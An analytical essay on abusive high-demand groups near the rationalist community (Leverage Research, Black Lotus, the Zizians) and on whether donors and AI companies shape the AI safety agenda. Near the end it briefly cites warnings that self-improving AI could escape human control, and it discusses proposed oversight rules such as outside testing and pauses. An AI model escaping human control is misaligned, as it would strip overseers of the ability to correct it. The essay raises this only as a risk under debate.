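Neoreactionaries never ran the rationalist community, but a few small groups on its edges organised their lives around doctrines that most rationalists would find bizarre. Their members developed these doctrines themselves, often while trying to think more clearly than other people, rather than adopting them from an outside movement.

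The fullest account is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an investigation in the magazine Asterisk by Ozy Brennan, the blogger who in 2017 had urged effective altruists to be open about their favourite causes. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. People who rarely talk to reporters trusted Brennan because of this closeness, but the sample was limited to those one insider could reach.

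Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The investigation focuses on three harmful ones, Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians. All three were high-demand groups, which take over much of their members' time, beliefs and relationships.

### Three doctrines

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, in 2011. It planned to work on existential risk and rationality training, and many of its people came from LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, introduced Leverage to the site's readers. He was excited to have another organisation in the field but had doubts about its research methods and its theory of the mind.

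That theory, Connection Theory, was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. In "charting", people drew diagrams of these connections. In "belief reporting", they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. According to Brennan, people then tried to live by the results. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that afternoon.

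When the researchers at Leverage noticed that Connection Theory did not explain everything, they tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but over time many decided that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Even choosing who would pick up the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic. The group eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

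Former members of Leverage Research disagree about how bad it was. In October 2021 one of them, Zoe Curzi, published a painful account, which the forum thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* brought to a wide audience. Leverage then interviewed other former members and estimated that three to five of about 43 people, or 7 to 12 per cent, may have had very negative experiences overall, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Leverage had an obvious interest in a low number. The people it interviewed disputed Curzi's general picture, although most thought she was honestly describing her own experience. Brennan's interviewees did not blame any single person. They described trainers who broke colleagues down in six-hour sessions and then could not sleep because their own sessions had given them panic attacks.

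Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its dominant leader was Brent Dill, whom Brennan calls an "alleged rapist". The camp borrowed ideas from the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension* that were supposed to let members ignore social norms and take charge of their lives. Because Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, he had a great deal of control over the others.

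Dill also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. He said men act mostly to get sex, and women mostly to get resources for their children. He would analyze any choice an outsider made until he found a selfish motive, and he would point out or invent ways that popular outsiders exploited weaker people. Someone who accepts this theory will explain away even an outsider's kindness as selfish. One interviewee thought the theory did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, and needed a long time to learn to trust people again.

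Critics named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the Bay Area in 2016 to work on the dangers of AI. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* counted roughly ten known members. LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to court filings reported in ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). The group's ideas included veganism, anarchism and the belief that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders. Brennan thinks the belief that mattered most came from decision theory, the study of how to choose well.

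Yudkowsky helped develop a branch of decision theory that accounts for other people's ability to predict your choices. A blackmailer who knows that you never pay has no reason to blackmail you, so a firm policy of refusing can be wise even if paying would be cheaper once the threat is made. In the unusual version that Brennan attributes to the Zizians, a person should always escalate in response to a threat.

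A simple model shows what this rule needs in order to work. Suppose that giving in to a threat costs 1 and fighting costs L, and that a share a of opponents would foresee the fight and so never make the threat. Someone who always gives in pays 1 each time. Someone who always fights pays (1 − a)L on average, which is less than 1 only if

a > 1 − 1/L

If fighting is twice as bad as giving in, a policy of always fighting makes sense only if it deters more than half of all opponents. If fighting is a thousand times as bad, because someone may die, the policy must deter more than 99.9 per cent. Police officers and courts are unlikely to be deterred, since they seldom know a stranger's views on decision theory and their duties make it hard for them to back down.

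### The criminal cases

Prosecutors link the Zizians to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of two members. No court has yet convicted anyone of any of the killings.

In November 2022 Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord in Vallejo, California, who had sued members of the group for unpaid rent, said that several people had attacked him on his property. They left him with a sword through his chest. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian and wounding Alexander Leatham. Prosecutors charged Leatham and Suri Dao with the attempted murder of Lind and the murder of Borhanian, on the theory that the attack caused Lind to shoot. Courthouse News reported in December 2025 that a judge had suspended Dao's case over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

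Lind had been expected to testify, but someone stabbed him to death in January 2025. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder of the killing, and he was awaiting trial at the end of that year. Three days after Lind's death, the border patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont, and he and one of its occupants, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the shooting that followed. The driver, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyers argued that there were reasons to doubt the officers' account (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). That September the court held its first hearing in more than a year, and the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

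In the remaining case, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania on 31 December 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle, an associate of LaSota. The district attorney said he was certain that she was in the house and had arranged the deaths, but he did not know who her co-conspirators were (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). He also conceded that there was no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*). Michelle Zajko denies any part in the deaths and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

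Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader. She is charged with gun, drug and trespassing offenses and with obstructing the Zajko investigation, but not with any killing. In November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself in a federal gun case, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

Brennan treats the facts of the attack on Lind and the shootout in Vermont as settled, and then explains the motive. Until the trials are over, that explanation rests on unproven acts.

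### How a group gets there

Brennan reads the Sequences, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky that drew the community together, as implicitly promising that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can solve their own problems and join the few who will shape humanity's future. Readers who join hoping for this find ordinary people whose techniques they could have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Yudkowsky shows little interest in being a guru. He keeps company with people who disagree with him and seldom tells his readers to do anything, so those who still want a teacher to remake them have to look elsewhere.

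The people with the most to gain from such a promise are often those in the most trouble. Brennan found that most members of the damaging groups were in a precarious position because they were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay for a bed in one of the most expensive regions of the United States. Many were transgender, and some transgender people's families have cut them off. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that members of the same group could have very different experiences. She thought one of the main differences was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

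Rationalists also tend to think that respectable opinion is badly wrong about some important things. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that this leads them to work things out for themselves, and that some of them are not good enough at it. Leverage, for example, justified its research by arguing that psychology lagged behind its potential, partly because the field had not completed the early steps of a science. Many psychologists might agree, but that doesn't mean a few dozen people in shared apartments could do better.

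People who distrust experts and then find that they can't do better alone may look for someone who seems to have thought harder. As Taylor put it, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." This is usually harmless. Many effective altruists defer to more experienced members, and Brennan thinks the result is only some poorly considered opinions about charities. It becomes dangerous when the authority is wrong about how to treat people, because the follower no longer relies on ordinary experts or their own judgement to notice the error.

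Two habits that rationalists admire can make mistakes more harmful. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means following a belief to all its implications and acting on them. The other is "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual means that break the rules. If an argument has eight independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, all eight will hold only about 43 per cent of the time. Somebody who quits a job or picks a fight because of such an argument risks far more than the embarrassment a mathematician would risk by publishing it.

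The belief that AI may soon kill everyone makes almost any sacrifice look small. It is especially hard on people who accept it but lack the skills to work on AI safety, and some of them join any project that seems likely to help. Dill made a similar argument about himself. He convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that no amount of their time or money was therefore too much to spend on his recovery. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that such high stakes distort people's sense of scale, so that an argument about who washed the dishes seems momentous and a gunfight with the police seems ordinary.

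Isolation then cuts members off from people who might object. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialised with one another, and the organisation provided their meals and transport and handled their post. Each research group kept its work secret from the others, so the healthier groups could not see what was going wrong elsewhere. The secrecy was well enough known that Leverage Research includes "Why was Leverage 1.0 secret?" in its list of common questions. Leverage 1.0 is its name for the organisation before a restructuring in 2019. Leverage also disliked firing people, so it moved those who were suffering, or making others suffer, from one group to the next.

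In Black Lotus the filtering was deliberate. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others, and if three said he was wrong and a fourth said he was right, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector. If each follower has a one in four chance of agreeing with Dill, the chance that at least one of four will agree is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. With eight followers it is about 90 per cent. The objector would therefore usually hear from a friend who took Dill's side, even though most of the group thought Dill was wrong.

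Only talk remained, and one interviewee remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip revealed an intention to let down one's comrades. A theory about someone's hidden motives is hard to refute in such a conversation, because the accused can only deny it, and the theory already predicts that people deceive themselves.

### What protected the others

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, had several of the same features. Its founders meant it to recruit talented young rationalists, and one member, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He told Brennan that he used to get out of bed by reminding himself that the future of the observable universe depended on it. But the task he got up to do was learning to program. People from Benton House and similar groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming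 job, helping someone immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Blume now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

Brennan concludes that the more a rationalist group does in the outside world, and the less it talks about its own members' minds, the healthier it stays. Within Leverage, the research groups with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve, were generally better places to be than those that spent their days on Connection Theory. A former member who wrote that Leverage had done them more good than harm gave a similar explanation, saying they had spent their time there building an outside company.

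A practical task can protect people from a group's doctrine. Whether code runs doesn't depend on what the group believes. Customers and employers bring in outside opinions. The work also teaches skills that people can use to earn a living elsewhere, which makes them freer to leave.

However, the practical groups may have done better because they attracted or kept members who were already coping, since people in the middle of a breakdown are unlikely to take on a project like launching a cryptocurrency. Black Lotus also fits the finding poorly, because it had a very visible task. One member had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He led a dozen people through sixteen-hour days and discovered that he was good at it. The abuse took place at the same camp. Another interviewee said that Black Lotus was wonderful when Dill was away, which suggests that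 the leader mattered more than the activity in this group.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is an even closer comparison with Leverage, since it also developed techniques for changing how people think. Both before and after it narrowed its mission in 2016, it mostly tested these techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each. Brennan says it kept those that seemed to leave participants happier and better off. In one insider's less flattering recollection, CFAR chose classes mostly by how useful its own staff felt they were. If the insider was right, something other than good measurement protected CFAR, perhaps just the volunteers' freedom to go home after an hour.

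### Belief or control?

According to Brennan, many academics who study abusive groups treat the groups' doctrines as secondary. They think threats, lack of sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader control the members, and that the beliefs are rationalisations. Selznick tended towards the same view in his analysis of Communist parties. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their own groups were different and that the beliefs came first.

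Brennan agrees with them, and points out that the Zizians argued for their decision theory long before any violence. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she would have had no opportunity to control him. But a marriage licence connected Snyder to Youngblut, so he was not simply a solitary reader. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to stop him from testifying, a motive that doesn't depend on any decision theory. The group also practised a technique that was supposed to let half the brain sleep while the other half stayed awake. In practice they would have lost sleep, and Brennan acknowledges that the technique probably harmed their reasoning. The Zizians have no former members to interview, so Brennan describes any account of their inner workings as speculative.

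The interviewees from the other groups have first-hand knowledge, but they may not be the best judges of this question, because having believed a bad theory is probably less humiliating to remember than being controlled by a bad man.

The three groups suggest that both explanations are partly right. Their doctrines had little in common, but all three had isolation and endless conversation, as we would expect if those habits caused much of the harm. But the harm took different forms. Leverage's researchers grew frightened of one another's demons, Dill's followers lost their trust in outsiders, and only members of the group that reportedly believed in escalation now face murder charges. Isolation and control could explain why members failed to correct their beliefs, while the beliefs shaped what they did next. This conclusion rests on three cases, all chosen because they went wrong, and a few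 more groups like Benton House could overturn it.

### Captured, or split off?

None of these groups captured the wider community. They did not control LessWrong, MIRI or CFAR, and those organisations did not take up their ideas about demons or brain hemispheres in their work. The Zizians were openly hostile to two of those organisations. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR programme because LaSota had behaved strangely at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. The split had become bitter by 2019, when LaSota, Borhanian and two others protested in robes and masks outside a CFAR retreat and the police arrested all four.

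Leverage stayed closer to the wider community. A critic alleged in a forum comment that it placed spies in other organisations and tried to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism. That would have been entryism, but the claim rests on one person's word, and nothing in the Centre's public work suggests that Leverage ever directed it. An anonymous list of complaints included the accusation that Leverage used several organisations so that it could talk to each donor about the topics that donor liked. The former member who had benefited from Leverage objected that such lists seemed hand-picked to make it look bad. Leverage itself turned from psychology to the occult, which was goal drift.

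The community did supply all three groups with people. Olli Payne moved from New York to the Bay Area in April 2018, went to several effective altruism meetups, and met Leverage's staff at a party in their apartment after one of the movement's conferences. Payne then attended a workshop at Paradigm, a training company tied to Leverage, found its tools "incredibly useful" and later worked there. Nothing in this account suggests deception, but someone who meets a group through a movement they trust may assume the movement has checked it. Many of the movement's members had doubts about Leverage that a newcomer would not have known about.

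The community was slow to put such doubts in writing. LessWrong's staff at Lightcone interviewed many people about Leverage and meant to publish a full account, but other work prevented it. Newcomers have had to rely on personal testimony, and a forum comment from April 2026 still links to the thread about Curzi.

The Zizians did the most damage to the community's public reputation. Courthouse News calls them an "anti-AI group" whose members "claim AI is a danger to humanity", a description that also fits thousands of people who have never threatened anyone. Snyder dictated a letter to Yudkowsky from jail, saying that he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, but the letter gave newspapers another reason to mention the two men together. Nobody has measured whether the publicity reduced recruitment. It is also unclear whether rationalists form more abusive groups than other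 people do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they don't, and that murders attract more attention when the killers have an unusual philosophy.

A bad reputation can also make a group worse by isolating it. Leverage's staff went to fewer rationalist parties because they had to defend or apologise for their employer there. As a result, they lost touch with many of the people best placed to challenge their belief in demons.

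## Do donors and AI companies set the agenda?

Few people in AI safety have belonged to a high-demand group, but most depend on a small number of donors and companies for their income. A donor can change what they work on without giving an order, and sometimes without intending to.

Suppose a researcher has time to write only one grant application. She estimates that her favourite project would do 10 units of good and has a 20% chance of winning a grant, while a safer project would do 6 units and has an 80% chance. The expected values are 2 and 4.8 units, so she applies for the safer one. Because the donor never sees her favourite project, a search of the donor's files would find no sign of pressure, and the donor could sincerely complain that nobody proposes anything bold. Her estimate of the odds may also be wrong, since it probably comes from gossip.

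Evaporative cooling also happens here, because people who dislike a donor's influence are more likely to leave the field. A student who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to be polite about it now. An employee who owns $5 million of the company's shares would lose $1 million if they argued for a law that passed and cut its value by a fifth.

These pressures are real, but a grant alone doesn't show that money changed a group's position, because donors mostly fund groups that already agree with them. Anyone who claims it did has to know what the group thought before the grant, or find a case where its beliefs conflicted with its funder's interests.

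### Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was for years the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its staff chose the grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for most of them.

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new ones. The cuts came to less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. Berger apologised to the groups affected and called the field's reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. He named one excluded topic, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but published no full list. Readers pieced one together from what grantees had heard. It included wild animal welfare, the welfare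 of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and rationalist community building.

Some grantees said that Good Ventures would not fund right-leaning policy work either. Berger did not mention this in the announcement, but an update in October 2025 supports their claim. According to the update, Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of proposals on right-of-centre AI policy, which implies that the range had been narrower before. It was also willing again to consider research on digital minds.

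Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, gave his explanation in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a May 2025 podcast interview. He thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In Habryka's account, even a good project then needed an obviously low risk of embarrassment, not just a low one, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

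Funding only projects that "obviously" won't embarrass anyone could exclude many good ones. If 90 of 100 good projects would never embarrass anyone, but the staff can show this quickly for only 50, the other 40 go without money because nobody has time to discuss them.

The hosts warned that the interview was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka is also more critical of Open Philanthropy than this explanation suggests. When a listener took him to mean that it would do a fine job if Good Ventures let it, he replied that he thought its overall effect was bad even apart from its donor.

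Moskovitz had already answered much of this in 2024, in the comments under Berger's announcement. (He later deleted his account, so his comments now appear without his name.) He objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons. He said his energy, attention and political influence were "more finite than capital", and he felt responsible for whatever his money paid for. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for the attorney, but Open Philanthropy had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed the attorney.

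In the discussion, which took place soon after the Manifest festival, Moskovitz complained that rationalists actively made room for fringe opinions. He did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He also wrote that he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He said he generally thought the abandoned areas were valuable and hoped other donors would fund them.

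Despite the tone of their exchange, Moskovitz and Habryka both wanted more donors. Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders rather than from any formal control, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Habryka said he had spent years on projects to bring in other donors, and that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund them and discouraged him from continuing. Another commenter thought the refusal was reasonable because Jaan Tallinn was already funding those projects. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about the discouragement and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

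He also conceded, according to Habryka, that his decisions had a "chilling effect" on people in the field, and said he had not intended this. This is unusually good evidence for the mechanism because it comes from the donor. But he declined to explain particular decisions, saying that every explanation gave critics something new to attack, and chose to be "less legible instead". That choice is understandable, but it makes the chilling effect worse, because applicants who don't know where the limit is will stay well inside it.

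One donor's preferences clearly changed which projects got money, but it is much harder to show that they changed what anyone believed. Habryka, who lost funding, said to Moskovitz in the same discussion that Moskovitz's giving as a whole was "quite bad for the world", and he has kept saying so since. Proof of capture would come from people who kept their grants and quietly dropped a subject they still thought important, but they have no reason to announce it. A donor who stops funding shrimp welfare hasn't captured anyone, because he never owed anyone the money. It would be capture if a group avoided working on shrimp to please him while still telling its members that it did, but nobody has identified such a group.

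The cut to right-leaning policy work could matter most to AI risk as a political cause. If the main donor funds advocates who appeal to Democrats but not those who appeal to Republicans, the field will look left-wing in Washington, whatever its members think. The choice may have been strategic. One commenter on the podcast argued that concentrating on the Democratic Party before the 2024 election had been the right bet. But grantees who had not been told the reason could only guess whether the cut reflected a strategy or one man's preferences.

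### Bankman-Fried's money

For most of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to join Moskovitz as a major donor. He had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the richest people under 30 in the world. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) traces Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism to a lunch in 2012. Émile Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist who is now among the movement's fiercest critics. By Torres's account, Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, at that lunch, and MacAskill became his moral adviser. Bankman-Fried then set out to earn as much as he could to give it away.

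Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and within months had promised well over $100 million, a good part of it for work on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had led the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. Bankman-Fried also gave about $40 million openly in that year's American elections, mostly to Democrats. Protect Our Future, a political committee he financed, presented itself as a campaign to prevent pandemics. It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy, in a Democratic primary for an Oregon seat in Congress. Flynn's opponents criticized the cryptocurrency money behind him, and he lost by a wide margin.

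FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that it had passed to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and many researchers lost grants they had planned their year around. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay back about $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. Prosecutors alleged that he had put more than $100 million of stolen customer money into politics, some of it through colleagues who gave to Republicans.

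There is little sign that Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement a new aim. People from the movement ran the fund, and they paid for what they already wanted to pay for, only faster. If anything, he took his agenda from the movement, and he benefited from its good reputation in return. In messages that Vox published days after FTX collapsed, he agreed with a reporter that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, though not entirely. The scientists on the advisory board of LaRouche's foundation had unknowingly given LaRouche a similar respectability.

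Time magazine reported in 2023 that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct from his former colleagues, starting in 2018. Effective Ventures hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Leaders who expected large gifts from him had a reason to discount the warnings, but they may simply have thought his former colleagues were bitter about falling out with him.

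The damage to the field's reputation extended to people who had nothing to do with FTX's money. Moskovitz found that outsiders saw him as one more "adherent of SBF's worldview", even though he had built his foundation years earlier. In 2024, almost two years after FTX failed, opponents of a California AI safety bill still listed Bankman-Fried first among the movement's billionaire backers. MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that after FTX much of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality".

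The collapse also removed the only donor who might have matched Good Ventures, leaving the field with one large donor again. Moskovitz recalled that the arrival of FTX had felt like the start of a field with many funders, and that once it was gone he became fixated on how much depended on him. His decision to narrow his giving makes more sense given that worry and the problems another donor's crimes had just caused him.

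### Ties to Anthropic

The next fortune to reach the field will probably come from an AI company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying that they would put safety first, and its links to effective altruism go well beyond the early investments by Moskovitz and Tallinn. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led the team that examined Open Philanthropy's reasons for caring about advanced AI, made the same move that November to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He announced it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he said that he spoke only for himself, though he had shared the post with both organisations' press offices before publishing it.

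Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, one hundredth of one per cent of the company is worth $150 million, roughly what Bankman-Fried's fund promised in total. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) complained that the sale had made billionaires and multimillionaires of many employees who are effective altruists or curious about effective altruism. Torres had predicted in September that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though the pledge doesn't settle who will receive the money. A charity that hopes to receive some of it already has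 a reason to be careful in how it treats Anthropic.

On the day of the share sale, people who share the fear of AI also attacked these ties. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argued that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to stop it, and called on humanists to lead instead. These two charges need different evidence. Closeness to the companies is a conflict of interest, and would matter even if everyone in the movement wanted humans to stay in charge. Openness to a future run by AI is a belief about what is valuable. Some philosophers hold it without owning any shares, and removing the money would not change their minds.

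A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, had launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control, and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the centre's more specific charges. The centre said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February 2026 Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause on its own if necessary.

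More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including some with opposing views on AI. Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the founders of PauseAI signed. So did Torres, who regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Anthropic's defenders can fairly ask why the signatories singled it out. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. The signatories answer that its rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company, so they judge it against its own claims. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, credits the company with bold stands and a relatively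 strong safety culture, but still thinks the best of the available companies may be inadequate.

The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence that commercial pressure changed someone's position. Anthropic made a written promise about pausing, then withdrew it after its stake in staying at the front of AI development had grown enormously. The timing doesn't prove the motive, because a company might also conclude that pausing alone would achieve nothing while others carried on. The change is still useful evidence because it lets us compare Anthropic's position before and after its stake grew, but it doesn't show that the wider AI risk communities followed the company.

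The statement counts against that. By 2024 the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. If his money had bought loyalty to Anthropic, the centre would probably not have organised the most prominent attack on the company, timed for the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Hendrycks also has ties to a competitor of Anthropic, having advised Elon Musk's company xAI. The centre somewhat understated its role at first. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), its press release for the launch, says that the centre "joined" a coalition in signing, but its newsletter said six days later that it had led the effort. The contact address on the statement's website had also pointed to the centre's role.

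Silence is harder to assess than public statements, and Anthropic's record on it is worse. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary posted on the EA Forum, the company put secret clauses in some severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it or revealing that the clauses existed. It dropped them only after public condemnation of OpenAI for a similar practice. One of Anthropic's founders described the agreements as ambiguous. The critic whose post the summary covers calls that a lie and cites former employees who say the terms were explicit. While such clauses were in force, outsiders could conclude very little from hearing few complaints from former employees.

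Money may not be the main connection between Anthropic and the movement. In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in these circles, treats effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as one "EA formation" with porous boundaries. He says that membership matters less than whether a person has absorbed the formation's characteristic way of reasoning. If he is right, Anthropic's managers and the people who run safety charities would often agree even without any money passing between them, because they learned to think in the same places. That would explain much of the agreement that critics attribute to money. But the idea is loose enough to cover nearly everyone, including Soares, who signed the statement against Anthropic, so we can't use it to identify which members of the formation serve the company.

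### Staying inside or leaving

The oldest argument for working at an AI company is access to its systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university can match. Developers keep their best models closed, so many researchers feel they have to join industry to study them. Employees can also change the product in ways that outside critics can't. Carlsmith, for example, now helps decide how Claude should behave.

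A company's staff may also restrain its managers. If everyone who worries about extinction resigned, people who worry less about it would still be building the most advanced systems.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which asked the researchers he had trained to resign from those companies. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and he granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He said he had fooled himself for years. He loved his research, so he believed what he needed to believe to continue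 it, and told himself that others would solve any danger in time.

He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" there, in which people accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own part of it as safe as they could. This shows how a job might change someone better than stories about bribery do. Such people can still believe everything they did about the danger when they joined, but no longer believe that anyone could stop racing.

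Another colleague, Joe Benton, had left two weeks before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was moving to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to "underinvest in safety" because falling behind is too damaging. He said this was not specific to Anthropic, although he attributed its lack of an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly to luck. If he is right, a well-meaning employer offers limited protection, since the pressure comes from the other companies.

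Bengio has an interest in the outcome too. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join it or groups like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His argument doesn't depend on this, but anyone who discounts what Anthropic's employees say because of their salaries has a similar reason to discount his appeal for recruits.

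How much good a resignation does depends on how easily the company can replace the person. If it can hire someone equally good next month, the resignation neither slows it down nor makes its models much less safe. Losing someone irreplaceable could slow the company more, but could also make its models less safe. So the case for staying and the case for leaving are both strongest for the same few people, and general advice to everyone at a company is bound to be wrong for some of them. Both sides could check whether insiders ever win an argument that costs the company money, though outsiders rarely see these arguments. The withdrawal of the promise to pause suggests that the cautious side lost at least one.

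### Do safety rules serve the incumbents?

Suspicion of the companies also extends to the laws they support. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal AI & Society, defines regulatory capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. It argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this, describes the harms that could follow, and calls for caution.

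The simplest way a safety law can favour large AI companies is by imposing a fixed cost. If the law requires audits that cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $20 million spends half. The large company could welcome the law because it gains an advantage over smaller rivals, even if it complains about the expense. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption doesn't help a rival that is already large or one that grows past the threshold.

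In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed stricter rules in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

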